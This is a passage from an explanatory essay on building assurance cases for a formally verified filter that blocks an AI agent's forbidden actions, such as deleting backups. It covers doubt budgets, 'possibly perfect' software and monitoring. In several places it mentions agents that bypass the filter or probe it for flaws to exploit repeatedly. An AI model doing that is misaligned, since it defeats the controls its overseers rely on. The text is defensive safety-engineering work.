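These methods address different faults in the server that runs `gate`. Compiling the Lean code directly would avoid mistakes in rewriting the filter. Differential tests would catch such a mistake if an input triggered it, and tests of the whole path could also check the shim, as Fonseca and colleagues' test kit does. None of these methods would reveal a web browser that bypasses the filter. A monitor could reveal it by comparing the deletions on the backup server with those that `gate` approved. By then the backup would be gone, so this check works best for actions that people can undo.

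### Adding up the doubts

An auditor can estimate how much doubt remains about each part of the argument. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from measurements.

| Possible fault | Doubt | Further work | Total doubt if the work halves this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker accepted a false proof | 0.1% | Run another kernel | 20.05% |
| The statement doesn't express the intended property | 5% | Obtain an independent restatement | 17.6% |
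| The model doesn't describe the machine | 10% | Compare the model with the system | 15.1% |
| The surrounding code breaks the guarantee | 5% | Test the shim | 17.6% |

The guarantee applies if none of these faults is present. The chance that at least one is present is at most the sum of the four doubts, 20.1%. This limit holds even if the faults are related, because any overlap lowers the true chance. If they are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 18.9%. If they overlap as much as possible, it is 10%. These figures assume that the list of faults is complete.

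Another checker barely helps, since even a perfect one would leave 20% doubt. Testing the model helps most, but only on the table's assumption that each doubt is equally easy to halve. If the restatement takes a day and testing the model takes six months, the auditor should get the restatement first.

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) also ranks faults in the checker last. Mistakes in formalising the requirements, design or assumptions come first, followed by gaps in what the proof covers. For small safety programs that have been thoroughly checked, Rushby considers it plausible to put the chance of each of the first two problems at about 1 in 10,000, and of a checker fault at 1 in 100,000. Such low figures would be hard to defend for a new definition of aligned AI. Even with a working program to copy, Amazon's engineers found 20 differences between it and their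 specification.

### From doubt to a failure rate

A 20% doubt about the guarantee is different from a 20% failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, separate the two with the idea of "possibly perfect" software. Software is perfect in their sense if it never suffers a critical failure, however long people use it. A program can meet its specification and still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong.

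Since perfect software never fails, the chance of failure on a given request is

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\Pr(\text{imperfect})\times\Pr(\text{failure}\mid\text{imperfect})$$

If there is a 20% chance that the filter is imperfect, and an imperfect filter fails on 1 request in 1,000, the chance of failure on any given request is 1 in 5,000.

Using 20% here assumes that the theorem, if it applies, rules out every critical failure. A theorem about forbidden actions doesn't do that if a combination of permitted actions can cause the same harm. On the other hand, a system may be perfect even if its proof doesn't apply, so 20% could be too high.

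The failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has to be an average over all the ways the filter might be imperfect. Suppose that 19 of the 20 percentage points are for flaws that cause a failure on 1 request in 1,000, and the remaining point is for a flaw that causes a failure on every request. The overall chance of failure is then about 1 in 98. Ordinary testing would quickly expose a flaw that causes a failure every time, which is a good reason to test verified software.

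Testing is much weaker against rare failures. According to Rushby, realistic random tests can measure failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. The aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours could take 114,000 years to test. A proof can support a claim about failures this rare.

The 1 in 5,000 result also differs from an ordinary failure rate. Over 10,000 requests, a system that fails on 1 in 5,000 has an 86% chance of at least one failure. The possibly perfect filter has only a 20% chance, because it may have no flaw and never fail. If an imperfect filter fails on 1 request in 1,000, then 5,000 requests without a failure reduce the chance that the filter is imperfect from 20% to about 0.2%. But the same trial would almost certainly miss a flaw that causes a failure once in a million requests.

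All these rates are valid only if future requests resemble past ones. They won't if an agent searches for a flaw and then uses it repeatedly. The cautious choice is then to use the whole 20%, which means treating an imperfect filter as one that always fails.

Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea for systems with a backup. In the early 1990s, Littlewood was involved in assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The system's main part had about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. A much simpler part, which didn't depend on software, could also shut down the reactor. Assessors can't simply multiply the failure rates of two complex systems, because a difficult situation may cause both to fail. But whether the backup is perfect doesn't depend on the situation, so if the main part fails with probability p and the backup is imperfect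 with probability q, both fail with probability at most pq.

The example uses 1 in 1,000 for the main part and 1 in 100 for the backup, which multiply to 1 in 100,000. It adds another 1 in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both parts, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. These shared causes account for half of the total, which is 1 in 50,000.

If we treat an agent's training as the main protection and `gate` as the backup, the multiplication also assumes that a flaw in the filter doesn't make the agent more likely to try a forbidden action. An agent that can probe the filter may violate this assumption.

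### The place of a proof in an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Assessors use such arguments for nuclear plants, railways and air traffic systems. The author states which harms to prevent and how much risk is tolerable, divides the overall claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they support the whole. For a claim that an agent won't delete a company's backups, part of the case might look like this:

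| Smaller claim | Evidence | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| `gate` returns only actions on the allowed list | Lean proof, checked by several kernels | A kernel bug that invalidates the proof |
| Nothing on the list can delete a backup | Review of each tool's abilities | `runShellCommand` on the list |
| Every action passes through `gate` | Inventory of tools and passwords, plus a monitor on the backup server | A deletion that `gate` never approved |
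| The shim carries out exactly what `gate` returns | Tests with long, split and malformed requests | One request that turns into two commands |

The proof supports only the first row. An auditor who sees the whole table can tell that a better proof won't help if nobody has inventoried the tools.

Several kinds of evidence can also support the same claim. Rushby's *What Use Is Verified Software?* describes testing and verification as separate "legs" of a case, each with its own uncertainties. Tests may miss a rare input that a proof covers, but they can expose a false assumption behind the proof.

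The argument connecting the claims needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby describe how two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe in February 2005 although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever appeared healthier. The chosen computer produced correct commands but couldn't send them. A separate device detected the low fuel, but another computer discarded its warning because the two control computers had not both failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

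The mistake was in the rule for judging which computer was healthy, so checking that each component met its own requirements wouldn't have been enough to catch it. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check claims from the safety case, such as whether each engine's tank has enough fuel. For an AI agent, that means monitoring the backups as well as the filter's output.

### Whether the figures are only guesses

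Nobody measured the 5% or the 10%, which is the obvious objection to these calculations. Littlewood and Rushby accept this about their own figures, which they describe as assessors' beliefs. They add that they had little idea what values assessors would choose in practice, because nobody had experience assessing probabilities of imperfection.

Records of earlier projects can improve the guesses. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses operating experience with similar earlier systems this way. An auditor of an AI safety proof could count how often reviewers found serious faults in comparable specifications. This works better for compilers and access rules than for definitions of alignment, which have almost no record of use.

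Rough figures can be good enough to decide what to do next. In the table of doubts, testing the model remains the most useful work even if the doubt about the model should be 6% or 20% instead of 10%, as long as the other doubts stay the same. The priorities change if the proof is a huge AI-written file and the only evidence for it is a successful build. The doubt about the checker might then be 20%, and running comparator with several kernels would be the most useful step and also take the least effort. An auditor can try several plausible sets of figures and see whether the decision changes.

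The objection is much stronger against using the figures to declare a system safe. Someone who needs a result below 1 in 10,000 can get it by lowering each guess a little. British assessors often guard against this with a claim limit, which bars claims of a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, whatever the evidence. Another problem is that an assessor's beliefs depend on one another, since discovering one misunderstood requirement should raise doubts about the others. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) were still working on this five years after Littlewood and Rushby's paper. A company that publishes "1 in 5,000" for its agent should therefore also publish the four doubts and the assumed failure rate, so that others can replace the figures they don't believe.
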